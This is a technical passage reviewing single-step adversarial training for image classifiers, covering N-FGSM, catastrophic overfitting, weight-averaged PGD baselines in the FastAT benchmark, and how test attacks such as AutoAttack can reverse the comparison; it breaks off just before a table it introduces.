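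RS-FGSM also starts from noise, but it keeps both the noise and the final perturbation within the budget. De Jorge and colleagues argue that this forces a trade-off between the noise and the attack. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and larger noise has moved an input value up by 16/255. A gradient step of 8/255 takes the value to either 24/255 or 8/255 above the original, and clipping turns both into 8/255, so the gradient has no effect. N-FGSM instead treats the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop or flip, and attacks the noisy image with a full step.

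The training images can therefore lie well outside the budget. At 8/255, N-FGSM can move an input value by up to 24/255. The root-mean-square change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2}\approx 1.53\,\varepsilon,$$

compared with ε for plain FGSM and 0.89ε for RS-FGSM. This is awkward for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter. N-FGSM's perturbations are the longest of the three, and yet it is the most stable.

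However, longer perturbations don't help unless the noise grows with the step. Plain FGSM still collapsed with a longer step. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a step of 1.25ε led to 0% robust accuracy with noise up to 0.5ε, but 49.68% with noise up to ε. When the step was 1.5ε, noise up to ε was no longer enough.

De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss of an N-FGSM network is close to linear around an image, much like that of a GradAlign network. They suggest that strong noise implicitly smooths the loss, which would give the benefit of GradAlign's penalty without the extra computation. Their evidence is mostly plots of the loss around an image, which support this explanation but don't establish it.

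### The 2022 sweep

De Jorge and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, again with PreAct ResNet-18, 30 epochs (15 on SVHN) and PGD-50-10 as the test attack. They used three seeds per setting. The table gives the robust accuracy of N-FGSM and then PGD-10, followed by the gap in points and, in brackets, as a share of PGD-10's accuracy:

| Budget | CIFAR-10 | Gap | CIFAR-100 | Gap | SVHN | Gap |
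|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43 / 79.47 | 0.04 (0.1%) | 51.02 / 51.51 | 0.49 (1.0%) | 86.44 / 86.94 | 0.50 (0.6%) |
| 4/255 | 67.09 / 68.29 | 1.20 (1.8%) | 39.50 / 40.59 | 1.09 (2.7%) | 72.53 / 74.76 | 2.23 (3.0%) |
| 6/255 | 56.62 / 58.85 | 2.23 (3.8%) | 32.06 / 33.65 | 1.59 (4.7%) | 58.42 / 63.90 | 5.48 (8.6%) |
| 8/255 | 48.12 / 51.33 | 3.21 (6.3%) | 26.46 / 28.55 | 2.09 (7.3%) | 45.63 / 53.95 | 8.32 (15.4%) |
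| 10/255 | 41.56 / 45.02 | 3.46 (7.7%) | 22.23 / 24.17 | 1.94 (8.0%) | 33.96 / 44.91 | 10.95 (24.4%) |
| 12/255 | 36.43 / 39.93 | 3.50 (8.8%) | 18.95 / 21.20 | 2.25 (10.6%) | 26.13 / 37.65 | 11.52 (30.6%) |
| 14/255 | 32.11 / 36.02 | 3.91 (10.9%) | 16.33 / 18.72 | 2.39 (12.8%) | – | – |
| 16/255 | 27.67 / 32.22 | 4.55 (14.1%) | 14.34 / 16.59 | 2.25 (13.6%) | – | – |

N-FGSM didn't collapse in any of these settings, although SVHN at 12/255 needed noise of 3ε instead of 2ε. The table therefore shows the gap that remains without collapse. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM trails PGD-10 by 4.55 points, close to the 4.36-point gap in the 2020 study for GradAlign, which prevents collapse in a different way.

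De Jorge and colleagues conclude that the gap between single-step and multi-step training grows with the perturbation budget. In percentage points, it grows on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but levels off at around two points on CIFAR-100 from 8/255 onwards. Relative to PGD-10's accuracy, it grows on all three datasets. The relative gap is the better guide here, because two points matter more when the multi-step model's accuracy is 17% than when it is 50%.

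If a gap of up to one percentage point counts as a match, the match ends at a smaller perturbation budget than either study's description suggests. N-FGSM is comfortably within this margin at 2/255 on all three datasets. At 4/255, it misses the margin by 0.2 points or less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is too little to distinguish from a match with three seeds, and by more than a point on SVHN. At 6/255, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion called the methods almost equal on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM is 2.23 points behind PGD-10 and RS-FGSM is 3.98 points behind.

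Plain FGSM did better than RS-FGSM at 6/255, with 56.33% against 54.87%. The random start and clipping make the training attack weaker, which reduces robustness somewhat at budgets where plain FGSM would have worked without them.

In de Jorge and colleagues' tables, RS-FGSM scores 46.08% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with almost no variation between seeds, and falls to 0% only from 10/255. This agrees with the 2020 study, although the paper's text mistakenly says that RS-FGSM fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as well as CIFAR-100. RS-FGSM did fail at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.01%, and on CIFAR-10 with a wider network. On SVHN it had already failed at 6/255.

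### Possible reasons for the remaining gap

PGD-10 was more robust than N-FGSM with practically no loss of accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. Training can often trade clean accuracy for robustness, but that doesn't explain the gap here. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 80.58% for N-FGSM and 80.71% for PGD-10. At 16/255, N-FGSM's was slightly higher.

As the perturbation budget grows, the gradient at the starting point becomes a less reliable guide to the loss across the box of allowed perturbations. N-FGSM and GradAlign keep the loss close enough to linear to prevent collapse, but some curvature remains, and PGD can adjust for it by recomputing the gradient at each step. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the attack more places to search, and that PGD can search them more thoroughly. This is plausible, but the size of the box can't be the whole reason. Training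 on corners alone worked as well as ordinary PGD-10 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment at 8/255, and a box has the same number of corners at every budget.

A stronger single-step attack can narrow the gap in robust accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, lengthening N-FGSM's step to 1.25ε raised robust accuracy from 48.12% to 49.77% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. De Jorge and colleagues also trained GradAlign networks at 12/255 and tested them at 8/255. These reached 50.60%, within a point of PGD-10's 51.33%, but their clean accuracy was only 73.29%. This would count as a match on robust accuracy alone, but the comparison is unequal because the PGD-10 networks were trained at 8/255 and might also have gained from a larger training budget.

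### Two-step training can collapse too

Training with two-step attacks can also collapse. In the 2020 study, PGD-2 averaged 9.92% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. On SVHN at 12/255, it averaged 14.30%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Spreads this large suggest that some runs collapsed while others stayed robust. GradAlign raised the averages to 29.80% and 31.26% and reduced both standard deviations to below half a point.

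De Jorge and colleagues saw PGD-2 collapse as well, and their figures suggest that the length of each step matters more than the number of steps. PGD-2 takes two steps of ε/2, so at a budget of 16/255 each step is as long as a single FGSM step at 8/255. The table compares the two methods at equal step lengths, which means that PGD-2's budget is always twice FGSM's:

| Length of each step | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD-2 | SVHN, FGSM | SVHN, PGD-2 |
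|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 67.62% | 86.50% | 73.29% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 49.58% | 13.61% | 20.68% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 38.13% | 0.56% | 0.02% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 9.60% | 0.26% | – |

FGSM and PGD-2 started to fail at about the same step length, between 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and around 4/255 on SVHN. The agreement is weaker on CIFAR-100, where FGSM was already unstable with steps of 6/255 but PGD-2 was not.

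The two studies disagree about SVHN in a way that fits this pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found FGSM stable at 4/255, and their PGD-2 networks reached a steady 47.28% at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found FGSM unstable at 4/255, and their PGD-2 networks averaged 20.68% at 8/255. Both methods take steps of 4/255 at these budgets. Some difference in the training set-up probably changed the step size at which training becomes unstable, though it isn't clear which.

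If stability depends on step length, PGD-10 is stable because its steps are short. The 2020 study used steps of 3.2/255 at a budget of 16/255, and the 2022 study used steps of 2/255 at every budget. Step length can't be the only factor, though, since N-FGSM takes a single step of 16/255 at a budget of 16/255 without collapsing, evidently because strong noise allows longer steps.

### Where N-FGSM collapses

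Even with strong noise, N-FGSM can still collapse at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues reported no collapse on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and 24/255, with robust accuracies of 20.62% and 15.30%. De Palma and colleagues trained the same network for 30 epochs, with five runs per setting, and N-FGSM collapsed at both budgets. It stayed stable on SVHN, where they tested it up to 12/255.

A different network and a longer schedule brought the collapse down to 16/255. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, raising the budget gradually over the first 80. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and averaged over five runs:

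| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |

At 8/255, N-FGSM was 2.38 points behind PGD-10. That gap is 5.9% of PGD-10's accuracy, close to the 6.3% in the 2022 sweep. But N-FGSM matched PGD-5, so whether single-step training matches multi-step training at this budget depends partly on how many steps the multi-step method uses. At 16/255, the 95% confidence interval for N-FGSM's average extended more than 11 points either way, which again suggests that some runs had collapsed and others hadn't.

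PGD-10 training doesn't always give the highest robust accuracy at these budgets. De Palma and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which trains on guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed perturbations, without using an attack. At 24/255 it reached 16.73%, ahead of PGD-10, although it was well behind on CIFAR-100. Robustness at such budgets also has limited practical use. De Jorge and colleagues' N-FGSM networks had a clean accuracy of only 40.16% at 24/255, and AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of the 2020 GradAlign networks at 16/255 from 28.88% to 20.56%.

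The budget at which single-step training begins to do poorly also varies with the task. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD both stayed stable up to 12/255 when fine-tuning an image transformer, and that the gap between them became much larger at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM comes within about three points of PGD-10 at 8/255. At the same budget on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM kept only 1.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

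## Whether the multi-step baseline was trained equally well

Even at a single budget of 8/255, the outcome can depend on which PGD model serves as the reference. Pan and Yao compared 19 fast methods against both plain PGD and PGD with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights as the final model. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 scored higher than plain PGD under AutoAttack, but none scored higher than PGD with weight averaging.

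### How long training weakens PGD

The wide network that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 lost about eight points of robust accuracy to robust overfitting. They trained it for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, and its robustness peaked shortly after the first cut. When they continued training a published ImageNet network at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% at its best to an average of 14.5% at the end.

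A study that uses the last PGD checkpoint as its baseline will therefore flatter single-step training. In the same experiments, the best RS-FGSM checkpoint reached 46.3%. That is 10.5 points below PGD's best checkpoint, but only 2.3 points below its last. (A 10.5-point gap is about twice what other studies found, so the two runs may have used networks of different sizes.)

Researchers had already misjudged a multi-step method because of robust overfitting. TRADES, published in 2019, seemed to outperform PGD mostly because its training was stopped at the right time. It trains on clean images and penalises the network for answering differently on altered ones. Its designers reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which many researchers saw as a substantial improvement over PGD. Rice and colleagues tested the best checkpoint of an ordinary PGD run, using the same network design and the same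 20-step attack, and got 57.7%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Early stopping on held-out images recovers most of the robust accuracy lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested other remedies on PreAct ResNet-18. Cutout, which masks a random patch of each training image, ended at 51.2% robust accuracy, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, ended at 50.9%. Early stopping alone gave 53.1%. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on this, reaching 59.8%.

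A short run can also avoid robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained RS-FGSM for 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell back to zero. The final network reached 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. The PGD models in the 2020 and 2022 budget sweeps trained for only 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, so robust overfitting probably did little to shrink the gaps in those studies.

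### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights. After each training update, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

Pan and Yao set τ to 0.9995, so the average w̄ mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, roughly. On CIFAR-10, with 49,000 training images in batches of 128, that is about five epochs. Training continues from w as usual, and Pan and Yao run the test attacks on w̄.

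Averaging the weights cancels some of their random movement and delays the effect of any lasting change, which can help single-step training a great deal. In the plain FGSM run that Pan followed through its collapse, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD-10 while the current weights dropped to 11%. Comparing an averaged single-step model with a PGD model without averaging would therefore be unfair, even if both had trained for the same number of epochs.

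### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. All runs used the same optimiser, a learning rate that rose and then fell over 100 epochs, and the same random crops and flips. They also used label smoothing, which replaces each all-or-nothing label with one that gives every class some probability. They tested only one perturbation budget, 8/255.

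The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, over three seeds. FGSM-FUAP starts its attack from a universal perturbation, one that works on many images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| Plain PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
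| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| FGSM-FUAP | 49.73 ± 0.12 | 25.95 ± 0.08 | 19.10 ± 0.18 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| Free training | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 |
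| RS-FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |

The choice of baseline matters on all three datasets. Counting every fast method in the benchmark, including those not shown here, gives:

| Fast methods that score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above plain PGD | 15 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 11 of 18 |
| Above PGD with weight averaging | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 1 of 18 |
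| No more than one point below averaged PGD, or above it | 5 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 18 |

Only LIET, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-FUAP come within one point of averaged PGD on all three datasets. With a half-point margin on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracies are much lower, only LIET and FGSM-PGI match.

The benchmark's claim that single-step methods "match or surpass" PGD training also depends on the baseline. The best single-step method beats plain PGD by more than five points on CIFAR-10, so the claim understates the lead over that baseline. Against averaged PGD, "match" is fair for a few methods, but "surpass" depends on LIET's 0.11-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao do use averaged PGD as the main reference when discussing the results.

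### What LIET, NuAT and FGSM-PGI add to FGSM

These three methods have the highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 among the fast methods. Each changes both the starting point of the attack and the loss:

- LIET computes an FGSM step for each class on a plain grey image, then randomly adds or subtracts the step for the correct class before attacking a training image, so that the perturbation reveals less about the label. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images.
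- NuAT starts from random noise and penalises the differences between clean and altered outputs across a whole batch at once. It uses the same penalty when computing the attack.
- FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations left over from earlier batches or epochs, or from a running combination of past gradients. It also penalises the distance between the network's output at this starting point and its output on the final altered image.

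LIET changes the attack to address a problem similar to label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced LIET, reports that after a collapse, a perturbation can contain label information, so that adding it to a different image makes the network more likely to choose the class that the perturbation encodes.

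*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced FGSM-PGI to get a better starting point without computing another gradient. Wong and colleagues had already started FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, but FGSM-PGI can also store a perturbation for each training image and reuse it in the next epoch.

### LIET against PGD with weight averaging

The standard deviations in the benchmark allow a rough test of whether LIET and averaged PGD really differ. An average over three runs with standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√3. For the difference between two such averages, the standard error is

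$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{3}+\frac{s_2^2}{3}}$$

On CIFAR-10, both standard deviations are 0.15, which gives √(0.0225/3 + 0.0225/3) = 0.12. LIET trails by 0.50 points, or about four standard errors. The same calculation for each dataset gives:

| Dataset | LIET minus averaged PGD | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.50 | 0.12 | −4.1 | −0.84 to −0.16 |
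| CIFAR-100 | −0.26 | 0.12 | −2.1 | −0.60 to +0.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.11 | 0.11 | +1.0 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

Three runs per method give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the intervals extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. Judged by these intervals, LIET is slightly less robust than averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, and the other two differences could be chance. All three intervals lie within one point of zero, so LIET counts as matching averaged PGD if the allowed margin is one point. On Tiny-ImageNet, it also counts as a match if the margin is half a point.

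The seed deviations don't include the error from the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same 10,000. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared, since they tend to fail on the same images. Pan compared which images 16 healthy models still classify correctly under AutoAttack and found an average rank correlation of 0.82. At that correlation, two models near 50% accuracy would disagree on about 9% of images, and the sampling error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.3 points. LIET's half-point deficit on CIFAR-10 would then be less than two standard errors, so it might not hold on new images.

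They also don't account for the effect of selecting the best of many methods. LIET had the highest AutoAttack score of 18 fast methods on Tiny-ImageNet, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to chance. Finally, all three runs of a method use the same settings, so they show how much the result depends on the seed, but not how much better another learning rate or amount of label smoothing might have worked.

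LIET and FGSM-PGI also had lower clean accuracy than averaged PGD, a difference that AutoAttack accuracy doesn't measure. LIET was 1.7 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.3 points less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet, in addition to its large deficit on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI trailed averaged PGD by 0.60, 0.61 and 0.22 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and its clean accuracy was 2.6, 1.0 and 0.2 points lower. It was slightly less robust than LIET, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it came closer to matching averaged PGD on both measures.

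### Which models had weight averaging

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, so neither gives any method an advantage. But they also list PGD with and without weight averaging as separate entries, which contradicts this.

Plain PGD was probably the only method trained without weight averaging. Its peak memory use on CIFAR-10 was 1.30 GB, compared with 1.39 GB for averaged PGD and the simplest FGSM methods, as expected if plain PGD kept no second copy of the weights. Pan later wrote that averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM model, so at least that single-step model used it. The benchmark's project page describes a shared configuration file and a separate one for each method, so Pan and Yao could have turned averaging off for plain PGD alone.

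If so, only averaged PGD received the same treatment as the single-step methods, so the 15 wins over plain PGD are weak evidence about the effect of the number of gradient steps.

The lack of averaging may not fully explain plain PGD's low score either. The PreAct ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained with PGD-10 and early stopping reached 53.1% robust accuracy and 81.8% clean accuracy without averaging. The benchmark's plain PGD model reached only 48.35% under a PGD-10 attack, but 85.35% on clean images. High clean accuracy with low robustness is typical of a network trained for too long, but Pan and Yao say they chose every checkpoint by its robustness on held-out images, so the cause is unclear. Averaged PGD doesn't seem to have the same problem, since it reached 55.05% under PGD-10, higher than the early-stopped network from 2020.

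Weight averaging can help some methods more than others, even when every method uses it. Pan retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's protocol, and the current weights collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. In the benchmark, averaging and checkpoint selection still produced an FGSM model with 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD had no such collapse. Part of the single-step methods' success is therefore due to averaging, though this doesn't make the comparison unfair, since anyone can use averaging with FGSM.

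### A multi-step baseline with the same penalties

Averaged PGD trains on an ordinary classification loss, whereas LIET, NuAT and FGSM-PGI all add a penalty. Comparing these three methods with averaged PGD therefore measures the combined effect of using a single step and changing the loss.

Multi-step training can use such penalties too. TRADES minimises

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x)\big),$$

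where f(x) is the network's output for image x, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. NuAT, as Teymourian and colleagues describe it, minimises

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big\|_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix with one row for each image in the batch. Both losses train on the clean image and penalise the network for changing its output under attack. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise describes NuAT's penalty as limiting the difference between clean and adversarial predictions.

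NuAT's penalty can improve robustness separately from the attack. When De Jorge and colleagues added it to N-FGSM, robust accuracy usually rose, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 80.58% to 74.61%.

N-FGSM and averaged PGD make a more equal comparison, because N-FGSM changes the attack without adding a penalty. In the benchmark, N-FGSM trails averaged PGD by 2.72 points on CIFAR-10, 2.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet. The 2022 sweep found gaps of 3.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, with a shorter schedule and a different test attack. The gap therefore remains when both methods use longer training and weight averaging. The fast methods that close it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 change more than the number of steps.

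It is less certain whether similar penalties would improve the multi-step baseline. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES had no benefit over PGD training when both methods used their best checkpoints. Under a slightly stronger attack than the original one, TRADES reached 55.0% and PGD 56.8%. But *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that TRADES did better than classical adversarial training in its early-stopped runs. Small differences in settings such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, may change which method does better.

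On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD reached 82.36% clean accuracy, while LIET, NuAT and FGSM-PGI reached between 79.72% and 80.98%. If a penalty gave up one or two points of clean accuracy for more robustness, a multi-step model could increase its lead. Pan and Yao didn't train a multi-step model with such a penalty, so their benchmark doesn't show whether this would happen.

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) examined more than ten fast methods and proposed one that combines a penalty with automatic weight averaging. The paper reports better results than advanced multi-step methods on four image datasets. Crediting the single-step attack for this would require a comparison with multi-step models trained with the same averaging and a comparable penalty.

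### LIET's designers ran the benchmark

Chao Pan is the first author of both the benchmark and the LIET paper, and Xin Yao is a coauthor of both. They also designed FGSM-FUAP and two related methods. Since they reimplemented every method in the benchmark, they could have unintentionally given their own methods better settings.

NuAT's results are a possible example. It scored slightly higher than LIET on CIFAR-10 but far lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues explain that NuAT's usual penalty weight, λ = 4, works for about ten classes but makes training collapse on datasets with more, so they used λ = 1 for those. Pan later saw the same effect in a method with a similar penalty. With a weight of 4, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to NuAT's poor scores in the benchmark, and smaller weights fixed the problem. NuAT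 therefore probably failed on these two datasets because its penalty weight was chosen for CIFAR-10.

The comparison with averaged PGD gives less reason for suspicion. Pan and Yao report that averaged PGD beat LIET under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they released the code. But they used the same heavy label smoothing, with a factor of 0.4, for every method. That setting may not suit every method equally well, and a separate search for each might have raised PGD's score by more than the small differences at issue.

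### Pan's later method

A newer method from Pan has the best AutoAttack results for single-step training under this protocol. Its main loss combines NuAT's penalty with a second one:

$$L(z_c,\,y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here z_c and z_a are the network's raw outputs for a clean image and its altered version, and Z_c and Z_a contain these outputs for a batch of B images. The nuclear norm discourages output changes that follow a common pattern across the batch, while the squared distance limits the change for each image separately. Both weights, γ and m, grow during training.

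To guard against catastrophic overfitting, the method also measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the network's weights to their running average. This happened in only one of the four final CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the final runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Pan's method | PGD with weight averaging | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
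|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | +0.70 | +6.2 |

The scores for Pan's method come from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Pan's method and averaged PGD are practically equal under AutoAttack, but Pan's clean accuracy averages 79.7%, which is 2.7 points lower.

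The lead on CIFAR-100 is doubtful because the two methods didn't get equal tuning. Pan copied the PGD scores from the benchmark but tried many penalty weights for the new method. With γ = 1 and m = 2.5, the new method's mean score on CIFAR-100 was 26.10%, below averaged PGD. The final choice of γ = 1.25 and m = 4.5 raised this by 1.05 points, about four times the lead. Pan's tables give AutoAttack scores for all these settings, apparently on the test images, so the test set may have influenced the choice. The standard deviation of 0.04 is also suspiciously small, since two nearby settings with four seeds each had deviations of 0.14 and 0.39.

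Tuning is a less likely explanation for the lead on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan kept m at its CIFAR-10 value and lowered γ from 4 to 1, mainly to stop the method from failing. A test with m = 5 scored 20.69% on its only seed, about the same as the final setting. The lead is 0.70 points, or 3.5% of averaged PGD's accuracy, and is well outside the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that a single-step method can surpass ordinary PGD with weight averaging on this dataset at 8/255. But Pan's experiments also show that the penalties strongly affect the score, and the PGD model had neither. Training PGD with the same two penalties, and tuning their weights just as carefully, would show whether the lead remains.

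## Why the choice of test attack can reverse the verdict

On CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.8 points more robust than PGD with weight averaging under one test attack and half a point less robust under the other. Pan and Yao ran both attacks on the same networks, so differences in training can't explain the reversal. Some apparent matches between single-step and multi-step training may therefore be artefacts of measurement.

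An attack can only overestimate robustness, because it may miss adversarial examples. For a network f and an attack A, measured robust accuracy is therefore

$$R_A(f) = R(f) + m_A(f)$$

where R(f) is the true robust accuracy and m_A(f) is the share of test images on which an adversarial example exists but A misses it. The measured gap between a single-step network s and a multi-step network p is

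$$R_A(s)-R_A(p) = \big[R(s)-R(p)\big] + \big[m_A(s)-m_A(p)\big]$$

A weak attack still measures the gap in robust accuracy correctly if it fails on the same number of vulnerable images for both networks. If it fails on more of them for the single-step network, it makes single-step training look better than it is.

### How single-step training can lead to gradient masking

Single-step training can lower its loss either by making the network robust or by making the training attack produce harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

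Tramèr and colleagues also showed that gradient masking differs from ordinary overfitting to FGSM examples. When they used single-step attacks on adversarially trained networks, even undefended networks easily classified the resulting images. If the trained networks had merely learned to recognise FGSM examples, those images should still have fooled other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes such networks as only "pseudo" robust and proposes three penalties to reduce the masking.

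It is less clear how strongly the training loss favours masking. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, accuracy against FGSM doubled at the collapse, so the masked network did much better on its training task. Pan measured the loss more directly by moving in a straight line from a network's averaged weights to its current weights and recomputing the training attack along the way. After a collapse, accuracy against PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and ended no lower. In Pan's run, then, masking did not lower the training loss, but minimising that loss did almost nothing to prevent masking.

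Gradient masking also affects defences unrelated to single-step training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as robust to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. These seven appeared to defeat iterative attacks, because taking more steps helps little if the gradient points in the wrong direction at every step. Athalye and colleagues got around them with attacks designed for each type of obfuscation.

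### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks that fail for different reasons. None of them needs tuning, so a tester can't weaken the test by choosing a poor setting. The standard version contains:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that uses the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy) and sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, then halves the step and returns to the best point so far whenever progress stalls. This catches networks that seem robust only because a fixed step size was unsuitable.
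- APGD-T, which runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes, using a different loss. It catches errors that are hard to reach by following the cross-entropy gradient.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It repeatedly treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. This can find errors that an attack misses when it only tries to raise the loss.
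- Square, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries. It can therefore succeed when gradients are useless.

The loss in APGD-T deals with a specific weakness of cross-entropy. Let z be the network's raw outputs, y the correct class and t the target class, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on be the outputs sorted from largest to smallest. The attack maximises

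$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The ratio divides the correct class's lead over the target class by the spread of the largest outputs. Multiplying every output by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't resist this attack just by producing larger outputs.

A network can resist a cross-entropy attack by making the correct class's logit much larger than the others. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit equals the probability the network gives that class. With two classes and a lead of 20, this probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Half-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the gradient can round to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

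AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein explain that different attacks can have similar success rates but succeed on different images. Suppose two attacks each break 45 images out of 100, and 42 of these are the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 55%, but together they break 48 images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 52%. Averaging the two results would still give 55%, which is too high.

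Square also helps diagnose masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it a strong warning sign when attacks without access to gradients succeed and attacks with access fail. Pan found no such sign in networks trained with the method that resets weights to their running average. On these networks, adding FAB and Square to the two APGD attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000.

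### The reversal in the 2026 benchmark

Pan and Yao tested every network with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps as well as with AutoAttack. The table compares LIET with averaged PGD at 8/255, in per cent:

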